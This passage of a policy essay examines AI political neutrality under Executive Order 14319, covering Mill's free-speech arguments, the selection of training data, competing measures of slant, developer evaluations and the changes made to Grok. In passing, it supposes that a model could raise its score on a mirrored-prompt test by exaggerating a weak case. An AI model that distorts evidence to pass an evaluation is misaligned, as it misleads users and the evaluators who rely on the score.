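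American courts have dealt before with speakers who lack rights. A federal appeals court once refused to hear a free-speech claim on behalf of Blackie the Talking Cat because a cat is not a person. But *The Listener's First Amendment* points out that listeners can bring their own claims. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans confirm with the post office that they wanted Communist propaganda from abroad, even though the foreign governments that sent it had doubtful free-speech claims.

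Courts do not always side with listeners. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist who had been refused a visa. The Court recognized their interest in hearing him but upheld the refusal because the government had a legitimate reason for it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributes this to the special rules of immigration law. Salib replies that the Court was just as lenient toward the government in *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), where journalists wanted face-to-face interviews with particular prisoners. If Salib is right, the law gives listeners a weaker claim when the speaker has none. But Mill thought silencing an opinion harmed listeners more than the speaker, so their claim can be strong under his argument even if it is weak in court.

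Listeners' interests do not settle which rules a government should adopt, though. Étienne Brown imagines a ban on selling chatbots unless developers can show that the chatbots are politically unbiased and reflect diverse views. On one reading of the right to receive information, the ban would violate it by keeping people from a chatbot they want to use. On another reading, the right obliges the government to help citizens become well informed and may even require the ban. Norton notes that American law already restricts some speech, such as misleading advertisements, for the listener's sake.

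Both critics and supporters of the order can therefore claim to defend the hearer. Mill cared most about whether hearers could find out that they were wrong. A rule that gives users more information, such as Norton's proposal to require disclosure when a machine produced a message, serves that interest more safely than a rule that takes information away.

Even if hearers are what matters, a model may play only a small part in their search for truth. Cosmos Institute's *AI doesn't seek truth, people do* argues that people seek truth by testing their convictions against evidence and each other, and that a system does not seek truth by giving an answer, even a correct one. Bartow (2017), in *Could There Be Free Speech for Electronic Sheep?*, recalls that the free-speech scholar Edwin Baker similarly thought the First Amendment existed to promote human liberty. On this view, steering a model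 might not affect anything important, because people can go on arguing.

The institute does not draw that conclusion. It uses Mill to argue for systems that bring disagreements into the open over systems that present their answers as beyond scrutiny. That seems right, since people cannot test their convictions against objections they never hear. But the doubt somewhat weakens the argument about dead dogma. Mill wanted people to hear objections from someone who believes them. He thought hearing them from a teacher was a poor substitute, and a model that argues the other side on request is more like that teacher. Hearers therefore lose less when the model's version of an argument is missing than when the economist's is, unless the model's version is the only one they were going to hear.

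### Encyclopedias leave things out too

Nobody accuses encyclopedia editors of assuming they are infallible when they leave out an astrologer's account of the planets, and readers trust an encyclopedia because editors choose what goes in it. A chatbot that answers factual questions serves much the same purpose. If the comparison holds, training it toward well-supported conclusions is ordinary editing, and a developer who declined to do so would be editing badly.

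American law increasingly favors editors. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (Mei 2026) traces a shift since the 1970s from protecting the free circulation of information to protecting editors' control over it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court described social media platforms' rules for choosing and ordering posts as expressive choices, and Barthold argues that the same principle extends to companies that select training data and build guardrails. Étienne Brown is less sure that it covers training. Expressive conduct normally has to convey a message that its audience would recognize, and users may not think a developer is saying anything when its model declines to indulge a violent fantasy.

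A legal right to edit does not show that the editing is harmless. As Blasi (2024) emphasizes in *Is John Stuart Mill's On Liberty Obsolete?*, Mill thought private control of opinion deserved as much attention as government control. Blasi also notes that *On Liberty* does not discuss private control in limited settings such as schools and workplaces, which exist to do a specialized job rather than to influence public opinion. This omission helps the encyclopedia comparison. An encyclopedia of birds probably belongs with these settings, as does a chatbot that helps people with their tax forms. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't, because people can ask it about anything.

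A chatbot's omissions are also harder to notice than a reference work's. An encyclopedia's reader can see from the index that an entry is missing and check a rival work. Everyone with the same edition sees the same page, so a critic who finds a gap can show it to all the others. Wikipedia also publishes nearly every change to an article, along with the editors' arguments about it. A chatbot composes a new answer for each user. Someone who asks about the pay gap and reads only about occupation and hours has no index to consult, and a critic can point only to particular conversations.

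The number of people affected makes this worse. Barthold reports that nearly three-quarters of Americans under thirty use AI to find information. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warned that one system could tell personalized lies to millions of people. Popular encyclopedias also have large audiences, but their pages are public, so more readers means more people who might spot a mistake and correct it for everyone. When answers are private, a larger audience may just mean that more people miss the same thing, although how far people depend on a few models is an empirical question.

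The Cosmos Institute makes a related complaint about automated content moderation, that users can appeal the removal of a post but cannot contest the policy that set in advance which claims were open to debate. The institute prefers systems such as Community Notes on the social network X, where users add context to disputed posts and a note becomes prominent if people with different viewpoints find it helpful. It admits that notes can appear late or not at all, and that a search for common ground may sideline unusual views.

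The encyclopedia comparison is most useful as advice to developers. A company that publishes its editorial policy, keeps a public record of changes and has its model cite sources gives readers some of what a good reference work offers. Each of these practices makes the company's selection less like silencing.

### Every model learns from selected text

Zhang (2024), in *ChatGPT as the Marketplace of Ideas*, describes the training data for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. OpenAI collected about 499 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. About 410 billion (82%) came from a filtered crawl of the web, and 3 billion (0.6%) came from Wikipedia. Somebody had to choose those sources and design the filter. Zhang adds that a model is more likely to repeat a claim the more often it appears in the training text, so a developer who did no further training would still have a model that favors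 whatever people write most often.

If selection is unavoidable in training, steering a model away from disfavored conclusions does not clearly corrupt anything. A censor interferes with an existing debate, but no model exists before developers shape it.

Mill did not object to selection itself, however. Scientists discard bad measurements, and Joshi's distinction between rejecting a paper for poor quality and censoring it applies to training too. Selection by evidence keeps or drops a text for reasons that bear on its reliability, such as its methods, data and sources, while selection by conclusion does so because of what the text concludes. The test is whether the decision would change if the text had reached the opposite conclusion with equally good support. A filter that removes retracted papers would make the same decision, but one that removes papers attributing the pay gap to working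 hours would keep a paper that rejected that explanation.

The supposed link between vaccines and autism is a hard case. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of twelve children that suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. *The Lancet* retracted it in 2010, and studies of hundreds of thousands of children have found no link. A developer who drops Wakefield's paper from the training data is selecting by evidence. But if the developer also tells raters to mark down every answer that says this vaccine causes autism, the raters look only at the conclusion, so the instruction fails the test.

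But the instruction seems reasonable. Raters cannot review the epidemiology each time they compare two answers, and the instruction summarizes a review that other people have done. Schoolteachers rely on such summaries too. Without them, a developer could hardly train a model to state even settled facts, such as that the Earth goes around the Sun.

The distinction survives if it accounts for new evidence. A rule about a conclusion can stand in for the evidence as long as the developer can produce that evidence and would change the rule if the evidence changed. The model should also be willing to discuss the opposing case. If it says the vaccine does not cause autism, describes the large studies and explains what was wrong with Wakefield's paper, it gives users the means to check its answer, which they lose if it refuses the topic or denies that anybody ever reported a link. Mill made much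 the same distinction between acting on a belief and forbidding its refutation.

Selection by evidence can go wrong in the opposite way, when a rule about methods settles much of a dispute. Suppose women earn 82 cents for every dollar men earn, and adjusting for occupation, hours and experience raises this to 92 cents. A developer decides to keep only studies that make all three adjustments, because it considers them more rigorous. The filter ignores what each study found, but it removes the work on whether discrimination accounts for part of the 10 cents that the adjustments explain, by affecting which occupations women enter. The model is left with studies in which discrimination might explain only the remaining 8 cents.

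So besides testing a filter on individual texts, the developer should ask whether it would have kept the filter if the overall result had favored the other side. Outsiders cannot verify the developer's answer, but the developer could write down its filtering rules and the reasons for them before measuring their effect on disputed questions, as medical researchers register a trial's design before they see the results. The rules could still be wrong, but it would be harder to choose them for the answer they produce.

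### Open discussion often fails to find the truth

Mill valued discussion because people use it to correct their mistakes. If discussion seldom corrects them, suppressing an opinion does less harm than he thought, and a developer who trains a model toward expert consensus might benefit the public.

Most critics target the marketplace of ideas, a metaphor that goes back to a 1919 dissent by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes. Holmes proposed to judge an idea by whether it could win people over in open competition. The philosopher Alvin Goldman and the economist James Cox replied in 1996 that economic theory does not predict that true ideas will win. Competitive markets tend to supply what buyers want, and if people want flattering or exciting stories, an efficient market will produce them. In a sentence that Zhang quotes, Goldman and Cox insist that truth "depends on the way the world actually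 is", whatever people believe.

Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar whom Zhang also cites, pointed out that accuracy is only one factor in whether people accept a claim, and that conspiracy theories often do well against the truth. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter has drawn a comparison with courts, which try to discover the truth by excluding much of what people want to say. Rules of evidence exclude most hearsay, for example, because jurors may give it too much weight. Leiter hesitates to extend this approach to public debate, largely because he distrusts the people who would regulate it.

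Blasi lists ways digital technology has made matters worse. The companies that decide what people see select for clicks, whereas publishers' commercial interests conflicted less with helping readers understand. People can drown out an argument with noise or organize mass harassment of whoever made it. Audiences can also shut out the strongest challenges to their beliefs more easily than Mill's contemporaries could.

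These are good reasons to reject Holmes's test, but Mill never proposed it. He thought popular opinions were seldom the whole truth and that persecution could defeat a true opinion for centuries. He needed to claim only that people are more likely to find errors where they are free to point them out.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much that claim requires. Suppose an authority is right on 90% of questions and never changes its mind. Public debate begins with 30% of prevailing opinions wrong but corrects a fifth of the remaining errors every decade. After n decades, the share still wrong is

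0.30 × 0.8^n

which drops below 10% after about fifty years. Until then, people would have fewer false beliefs if they deferred to the authority.

This assumes that debate never replaces a truth with a falsehood, which the critics deny. If debate corrects a share c of errors each decade and corrupts a share e of true beliefs, the proportion of false beliefs eventually settles at e/(c + e). Debate then does better than the authority only if it corrects errors at more than nine times the rate at which it corrupts truths. If it corrects one error in five each decade, it must corrupt fewer than about one true belief in 45. Nobody has measured these rates for public debate as a whole, and they surely differ between physics and politics. An authority that revised its rulings would do better than the one imagined here, but it would need critics to tell it which rulings to revise.

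Blasi concludes that *On Liberty* is not obsolete. On his reading, Mill cared most about keeping public opinion open to correction, and this matters more when it is harder to achieve. Mill himself complained in 1836 that "the world reads too much and too quickly to read well", and still wrote *On Liberty* two decades later. Blasi shows that Mill's aim is worth keeping. He is less successful at showing that open discussion still achieves it, and he relies partly on faith that audiences can learn to resist manipulation.

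He also finds in Mill a rule that developers could use. Mill wanted public opinion to condemn people who argue dishonestly or misrepresent their opponents, whichever side they took. Raters could likewise mark down any answer that misstates the opposing case, whether the answer attributes the pay gap to discrimination or to working hours.

### Replacing truth as the goal

Zhang accepts most of the criticisms of the marketplace of ideas and applies them to chatbots, which also learn from unreliable text and biased raters. He concludes that neither companies nor regulators should make truth-seeking the goal of governing what AI says, at least about ideas rather than facts. He argues that nobody expects one best product to take over every market, and that people value being able to choose for themselves.

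Instead, Zhang would train models to present competing viewpoints, each with sufficient justification. He borrows from the legal scholar Joseph Blocher, who thinks free speech should aim at knowledge, which requires good reasons as well as true beliefs. Under this approach, regulators would tolerate a false statement if it came with good enough reasons, and developers would rely less on refusals.

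Zhang cites research on three ways to build such pluralism into a model. Asked about the pay gap, an "Overton" model would set out the whole range of reasonable answers. A "steerable" model would answer from whatever perspective the user chose, and a "distributional" model would give each answer in proportion to how many people in some population hold it. Zhang's requirement of justification matters most for the distributional model, because an explanation's popularity is weak evidence of its merits.

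The proposal fits Mill's hopes for discussion better than a model that delivers verdicts, but the comparison with products is weak. Two people can both be satisfied with different shoes, but they can't both be right if they disagree about a drug's safe dose. Zhang distinguishes ideas from facts to address this, but somebody then has to decide whether an explanation of the pay gap is an idea or a fact, and when its justification is sufficient. The president's order leaves similar decisions to officials, though Zhang's approach has the advantage that readers would see the reasons and could reject them.

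Evans and colleagues propose a less demanding standard of truth, under which AI systems would avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that a system of its time should have recognized as unacceptably likely to be false. They expect large benefits, because people could trust what such systems told them. But they worry that the standard could make beliefs hard to revise. In their example, politicians appoint sympathetic judges, human or AI, to the body that rules on what is true. Later rulings follow the early ones as precedents, or rely on AI systems that the same body has certified as truthful. Mistakes in the early rulings could last for a long time, even after the politicians have gone.

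Something similar could happen under the US rules. GSA's final clause lets the government run automated assessments of a model's truthfulness. If officials used one approved model to grade the next, an error both models shared would pass every time.

Evans and colleagues suggest several protections. The body should base its rulings on outside evidence, so that new findings can overturn them. A system should be free to state almost any opinion with a suitable caveat, such as that the body would probably consider it false. They treat a ban on stating certain opinions, even with careful caveats, as a warning sign. Allowing opinions with caveats would let a model report a minority view on the pay gap, but a developer could abuse the rule by attaching a routine disclaimer to claims it knew to be false.

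They also suggest having several bodies instead of one, while noting that this makes it more likely that some group will capture at least one of them. With five bodies, each with an independent 10% chance of capture, there is about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) that at least one is captured, but less than a 1% chance that a majority are. Several bodies therefore offer good protection if a majority decides, but if a developer has to satisfy all five, a single captured body can keep a true answer from the public.

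## Whether there is a neutral baseline to steer from

A neutrality mandate requires vendors to remove the slant from a model's answers, which assumes that somebody can say what an unslanted answer would be. Such a mandate can restore neutrality if testers can recognize a neutral answer. But if no answer is neutral, every mandate imposes a dogma of the officials' choosing, even when they think they are removing one.

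Executive Order 14319 leaves open whether there is a neutral baseline. Andrew Hall, a Stanford researcher who has measured the slant of many models, pointed out in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration had not yet explained how to define or measure ideological bias. Researchers, journalists and developers have tried several definitions, and a model can count as neutral under one and biased under another.

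### Models lean before anyone tunes them

The most literal baseline is the model before a developer shapes its opinions. If that model were neutral, a vendor could comply by leaving it alone.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the training data of three open model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose collections do not overlap. They used other language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 95% of the pretraining documents were neutral, and most of those had nothing to do with politics. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection. The ratio ranged from about 1.7 to 1 in one of OLMo's pretraining collections to about 6.3 to 1 in the example answers used for OLMo's post-training.

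To connect the text with the models' behavior, the researchers chose eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. They gave each collection a stance score on each issue,

(S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents supporting a policy and O the number opposing it. A collection with 300 documents for a larger welfare state and 100 against it would score 0.5. They then put 239 statements from European voting-advice websites to the models, in 72 versions each, with 30 repeats of every version, and scored the answers on the same scale from −1 to 1. Where the text leaned further, the models generally did too, with an average correlation of 0.88. Pythia was the exception. Its correlation of 0.66 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, partly because it gave so many invalid answers.

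The sample is only eight issues, and a correlation cannot show that changing the text would change the model. But most of the models already leaned the same way before post-training. A developer who stops steering therefore gets a model that reflects the people who wrote the most on the web, who were not chosen for neutrality.

The result also bears on the charge that companies built liberal models on purpose. The pretraining collections contained nearly the same political stances, so companies could have ended up with similar models without any plan. However, OLMo's post-training data had less political content than its pretraining data but leaned further left, so developers may have strengthened the lean, deliberately or not. The largest commercial developers don't publish their data, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis on the data behind ChatGPT or Claude.

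### Three measures and one question about executions

If the untuned model can't serve as the baseline, testers have to define neutrality some other way. One way is to place a model's answers on a left-right political scale and measure how far they fall from the center. A second is to test for even-handedness by checking whether the model treats pairs of mirrored requests equally. A third is to measure perceived slant by asking members of the public which way an answer leans.

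Suppose somebody asks three models whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. Model A answers that it should, because courts sometimes convict innocent people. Model B answers that supporters consider execution a just punishment for the worst murders, while opponents point to wrongful convictions. Model C takes no position and accurately mentions only that American courts have exonerated about 200 people sentenced to death since 1973.

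The user then asks each model for two speeches, one for abolition and one against. A and C write both equally well. B writes the speech for abolition and declines to write the other.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the center | Left | Neutral | Neutral |
| Mirrored requests | Neutral | Left | Neutral |
| Perceived slant | Left | Neutral | Left |

C scores badly on perceived slant because many readers would notice that its one fact helps one side. No two measures give the same results for all three models, but none is wrong, because each detects something a user might reasonably object to.

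The political center also differs between countries. According to Gallup, most Americans have supported the death penalty for decades, so A's answer counts as left-leaning in the United States. No country in the European Union executes anyone, and the same answer would hardly stand out there.

Federal agencies have not settled on one measure either. The Department of Energy's clause calls for a test with mirrored prompts, which A would pass. GSA's final clause lets officials look for "unsolicited ideological content", and A could fail that test if the tester thought the user had asked for arguments and received an opinion.

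### The Washington Post's test

The best-known recent test mainly measures distance from the center. In June 2026, Schaul asked six models more than two dozen political questions for the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) and told them to answer in no more than 30 words. A reporter marked each answer as containing a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both.

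OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers to political questions and only right-leaning arguments once. It favored abolishing the Electoral College, taxing the wealthy more and adopting single-payer health care. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* puts the share of exclusively left-leaning answers at 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. The share was 50% for Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab built on what it calls conservative principles.

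The 30-word limit affects these figures because it leaves room for one position with a reason, or two positions with hardly any reasoning. A balanced answer can still fit. This one takes 29 words: "Supporters say the Electoral College protects small states and encourages broad coalitions. Opponents say it lets a candidate win with fewer votes. Abolishing it would require a constitutional amendment." Gemini usually gave a similarly balanced answer.

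The limit shows what a model leaves out when it cannot include everything. A model that normally states a view and then explains the case against it may give the Post's reporter only the view. The 80% figure therefore probably overstates how often ChatGPT users get a one-sided answer. An Anthropic spokesman made this objection about Claude, telling Schaul that it generally has more space for context. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the percentages because all the models faced the same limit.

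The Post also tested the models through the interface for software developers, with its own short system prompt, rather than through the companies' consumer products. The models therefore probably lacked the instructions about balance that companies add to their chatbots. Google and OpenAI both said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the Post asked every question five times and found the shares fairly stable. A federal contractor that builds a tool on the same interface gets the model much as the Post did, unless it writes its own instructions.

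### How 10,000 Americans judged the answers

The Post took its questions from a study that Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College published in 2025 with Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford. They let ordinary people decide what counts as slanted. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments, or about 18 each. They compared pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics.

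Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, users, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the language models' answers as left-leaning. One widely used model leaned left on 24 topics. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), people rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.

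Democrats' agreement weakens the objection that Republicans simply dislike the answers. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the answers expressed more ambivalence and people saw less slant. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models. Hall told the Post that people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party. So for many questions, there is an answer that people on both sides find fairer than the model's usual one.

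Perceived slant is a flawed standard for a government to use because it measures how partisan an answer seems to readers, and a true statement can seem partisan, as Model C's did. If one party came to doubt a well-established finding, a model that kept reporting it in the same words would be rated as more slanted.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in their own models

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) starts from the premise that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says GPT-5 shows 30 percent less political bias than previous models*, OpenAI wrote 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from liberal through neutral to conservative. It checked the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side where several were warranted,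 and refusing without good reason.

GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than earlier models. According to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), OpenAI's models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. *OpenAI is trying to clamp down on 'bias' in ChatGPT* reported that strongly charged liberal prompts pulled the models furthest from objectivity. Some of what people call political bias may be flattery, because a model that mirrors its users will appear to lean whichever way they do.

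OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, so that percentage would be tiny even if many of the political answers were biased. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touch on politics, policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share were similar, OpenAI's figure would mean bias in at most 0.01 / 5.75, or about one in 575 political answers. The Post's 80% is too high for the rarity of political conversations to explain the gap. The questions and definitions also differ. The Post counted any answer that gave only one side, and it asked for verdicts in 30 words, which few people do.

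MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, called OpenAI's idea of bias too narrow. Its researchers said they had drawn biased answers from ChatGPT with entirely neutral prompts. In one, they told ChatGPT to answer in one word whether Republicans or Democrats were more responsible for the 2025 government shutdown, and then to explain its answer. The wording favors neither party, but it makes the model pick one and then defend the choice, so the model can stay neutral only by declining to choose.

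Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of whether a model treats mirrored requests equally. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, such as requests to argue for the Democratic and the Republican approach to health care. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies showed similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and bullet points for the other would get a low score.

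| Developer | Only left-leaning arguments (Schaul, June 2026) | Even-handedness (Anthropic, November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| xAI | 40% (Grok 4.3) | 96% (Grok 4) |
| Anthropic | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| OpenAI | 80% (GPT-5.5) | 89% (GPT-5) |
| Meta | Not tested | 66% (Llama 4 Maverick) |

The two tests ranked the four developers they share in the same order, though they used different model versions and measured different things. Grok and Claude were nearly tied in the middle on both tests, so their order means little. But Google did best and OpenAI worst both times, and the public had ranked them the same way in 2025.

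The gaps between developers differ in size across the two tests. Three of the four developers score within two points of each other in Anthropic's test, but their rates of one-sided answers in the Post's test range from 7% to 43%. A model can argue either side on request and still give one-sided answers when it isn't asked to take a side.

Anthropic designed the test and used its own model to grade the answers, which invites suspicion. It published the prompts and grading instructions so that others could rerun the evaluation, and it checked a sample with GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise, but the 8% disagreement is still larger than the gaps between Claude, Grok and Gemini. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* gives one reason the graders differed, which is that GPT-5 sometimes rated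 a pair even-handed when one reply was pleasant and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Claude also ran with its system prompt, which includes instructions on balance, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one.

Twin Cities News Talk's *Anthropic To Add Voter Data To Claude AI Before Midterms* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic's models had reached 99% on its even-handedness evaluation. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an automated audit, could not find how many pairs that run used or which model graded it. In the audit's own test of 36 mirrored pairs, two of the new Claude models gave even-handed answers on 34 to 36 pairs, depending on the model and the judge. With so few pairs, a result of 34 is compatible with a true rate as low as 82%. The score is good evidence that Claude now helps both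 sides about equally when asked, but it doesn't show that Claude has stopped giving the one-sided short answers that the Post found in an earlier version in June.

### Testers agree on rankings more than on thresholds

Automated tests raise a further difficulty because the models that do the grading have their own leanings. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that models often label neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models also missed most extreme content, correctly identifying 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. If a government used such a model to look for slant, its findings would contain these errors.

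Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, gave four models the same definition of neutrality and the same articles about 1,394 politicians, with one article from Wikipedia and one from Grokipedia for each politician. xAI generates Grokipedia with Grok and promotes it as less biased. DeepSeek judged 86.9% of the articles neutral, while Claude judged 25% neutral. Yet all four models, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia.

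The judges agreed about which encyclopedia was more slanted, even though they disagreed widely about how much slant is too much. The Post, Anthropic and the public show a similar pattern with chatbots. Testers can apparently establish that one source is more neutral than another without agreeing on how little slant counts as neutral.

A contract that lets an agency withhold payment for a "material failure" needs a threshold, and whether a vendor passes could depend on whether the judge is a model like DeepSeek or one like Claude. If the agency instead published every vendor's results on the same test, it would need no threshold, and buyers could still use the ranking.

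Some scholars would object even to the ranking. The Post reported the common argument that a middle position is itself a position and tends to benefit whichever side is already stronger. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* similarly calls true neutrality unattainable, though it says developers can approximate it, for instance by presenting all reasonable viewpoints or labeling slanted answers. The objection is correct that a middle position is still a position. Presenting both sides of the death penalty debate, for example, reflects a judgment that readers should decide for themselves. But people with opposite views on executions can both accept that judgment, which makes it a better basis for a public rule than either side's conclusion.

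### Does training for truth produce a lean?

If accurate answers favor one party, no model can satisfy a mandate to be both accurate and neutral. In 2024 Suyash Fulay and colleagues at MIT reported something close to this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They used collections of ordinary and scientific facts to train reward models, the scoring networks used in post-training, to prefer true statements to false ones. They then had the models score thousands of pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. On average, the left-leaning statements scored higher. The effect was strongest on topics such as climate, energy and labor unions, and weakest or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

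One explanation is that the facts favor the left on some of these topics. That is plausible for climate, where many right-leaning statements dispute well-supported findings. It is less plausible for labor unions, because a preference for stronger unions isn't a fact that a reward model could learn from science questions.

Later work supports another explanation. Training for truth may have taught the reward models to prefer text that resembles careful factual writing. If such writing on the web comes more often from the left, that preference would also make the models lean left, whichever side is right. Fulay and colleagues started from Pythia models, and Ceron and colleagues found about 2.5 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in Pythia's training text. But nobody has tested this explanation directly, and Pythia was also the model family with the weakest link between training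 text and answers, so the 2024 result still has no settled explanation.

Factual accuracy cannot explain most of what the Post found. The Decoder rightly notes that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus, so a one-sided answer can be accurate. But no body of evidence shows that the United States should abolish the Electoral College or raise taxes on the wealthy. Hall told Schaul that the speed of light has a simple answer, while on most political questions you "have to add your values on top" of the facts. GPT-5.5 added values where it could have described them, and Gemini's results suggest that this was avoidable.

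### False balance

A model that always gives two sides will sometimes mislead. Suppose a user asks what has caused the warming of the past century, and the model replies that many scientists blame human emissions while others point to the sun. The reply is literally true, because a few scientists have pointed to the sun, but it presents an established finding and a failed alternative as though the question were still open. The evidence for human emissions is overwhelming, and satellites that have measured the sun's output since the late 1970s have found no rise that could explain the warming since then.

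This reply would score well on all three measures. It falls at the political center. A user who asks about the sun first and emissions second would get the same treatment. Many readers would find it fair because it resembles the balanced answers they like on other subjects.

Mirrored requests can penalize an honest model. Anthropic grades whether the two replies offer similarly strong evidence. A model asked for the research showing that emissions cause warming, and then for the research showing that they don't, cannot truthfully supply equally strong evidence for both. It could raise its score by exaggerating the weak case or playing down the strong one. Testers can avoid this problem by choosing only topics on which the evidence is divided, but then the test depends on someone's judgment about which topics those are.

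Gemini's answer on military conquest is harder to classify. The Post asked whether the United States should use its military to take new territory for resources, and only Gemini offered an argument in favor, that expansion could strengthen the American economy. The question is mainly about values, so mentioning a case for conquest isn't automatically false balance, and Mill would have wanted people to hear it. But whether expansion would help the economy is a question of fact, and to judge the two sides, readers also need to know that the United Nations Charter prohibits such wars. Gemini could hardly explain either point in 30 words.

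Measures of lean also don't capture factual errors. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% had at least one problem when the researchers also counted bias and poor sourcing. An agency worried about misinformed staff would probably gain more from reducing factual errors than from moving a model a few points closer to the center.

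### Whether models moved after the order

Supporters of the order hoped it would make models more neutral, and critics feared it would push them to the right. In the earliest systematic comparison, Brookings found little sign of either. Around the autumn of 2025, it gave seven chatbots two political quizzes, using the same instructions the researcher David Rozado had used in 2024, and compared the results with his. One quiz was the Political Compass, which asks whether people agree or disagree with 62 statements, and the other was the Pew Research Center's typology quiz, which sorts Americans into groups from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". The mainstream chatbots still leaned left when they answered, except for Grok, which had moved to the right on the Political Compass.

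Quizzes are a crude measure of a chatbot's politics, because few users make it choose between "agree" and "strongly agree". Grok came out as an "establishment liberal" on Pew's quiz despite its shift on the other quiz. Arya was the most conservative model on both quizzes, yet in the Post's test the following June it gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Gab may have changed the model in between, but it may also be easier to train a model to choose conservative quiz answers than to make conservative arguments.

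Brookings also noticed that Claude Sonnet 4, released before the order, usually answered the quiz questions and added context, while Sonnet 4.5, released two months after it, refused far more often. But Sonnet 4.5 refused only 3% of the political requests in Anthropic's evaluation, so it seems to give its own opinions less often than Sonnet 4 did while still discussing politics. The quiz refusals therefore may not support critics who expect vendors to avoid sensitive subjects.

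The changes to Grok are unusually well documented. In July 2025, an X user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Elon Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version named low birth rates instead. According to Brookings, the New York Times put the same political questions to the May and July versions and found that Grok's answers had moved right on more than half of them, especially on government and the economy.

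Some of this is visible in xAI's published system prompt. Early that month the company added an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It removed the line within days, after Grok praised Hitler in public replies. Brookings thinks the broader shift more probably came from fine-tuning, which leaves no such public record. In the Post's test almost a year later, Grok still gave more left-only than right-only answers, but on transgender rights it took an exclusively right-leaning position that matched Musk's. The Decoder infers that someone intervened on at least some topics.

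Trump signed the order on July 23, after these changes to Grok, so it cannot have caused them. The changes are the clearest rightward shift on record, and they came from an owner's preferences, although xAI may have known what the administration wanted.

The order's influence on other developers is hard to isolate. OpenAI released GPT-5 two weeks after the signing, so it must have finished nearly all the training before the order, which therefore had little to do with the 30% reduction. Fortune (2025) notes that Anthropic had trained Claude for even-handedness since early 2024, but also that it now had to prove its neutrality while David Sacks was accusing it of pushing liberal ideology. Both companies published detailed evaluations within four months of the order. Political pressure probably encouraged them to publish, even if it did not change the models much.

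By June 2026, the deadline for agencies to put the principles into their purchasing policies had passed, and GPT-5.5 still gave mostly left-leaning answers in the Post's test. This counts against the fear that federal buyers would quickly move public models to the right, but it also suggests that the order had not made ChatGPT neutral. Claude's score on Anthropic's measure later rose from about 95% to 99%, which could reflect the order, the approaching midterm elections or ordinary improvement.

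### Evidence that would settle the question

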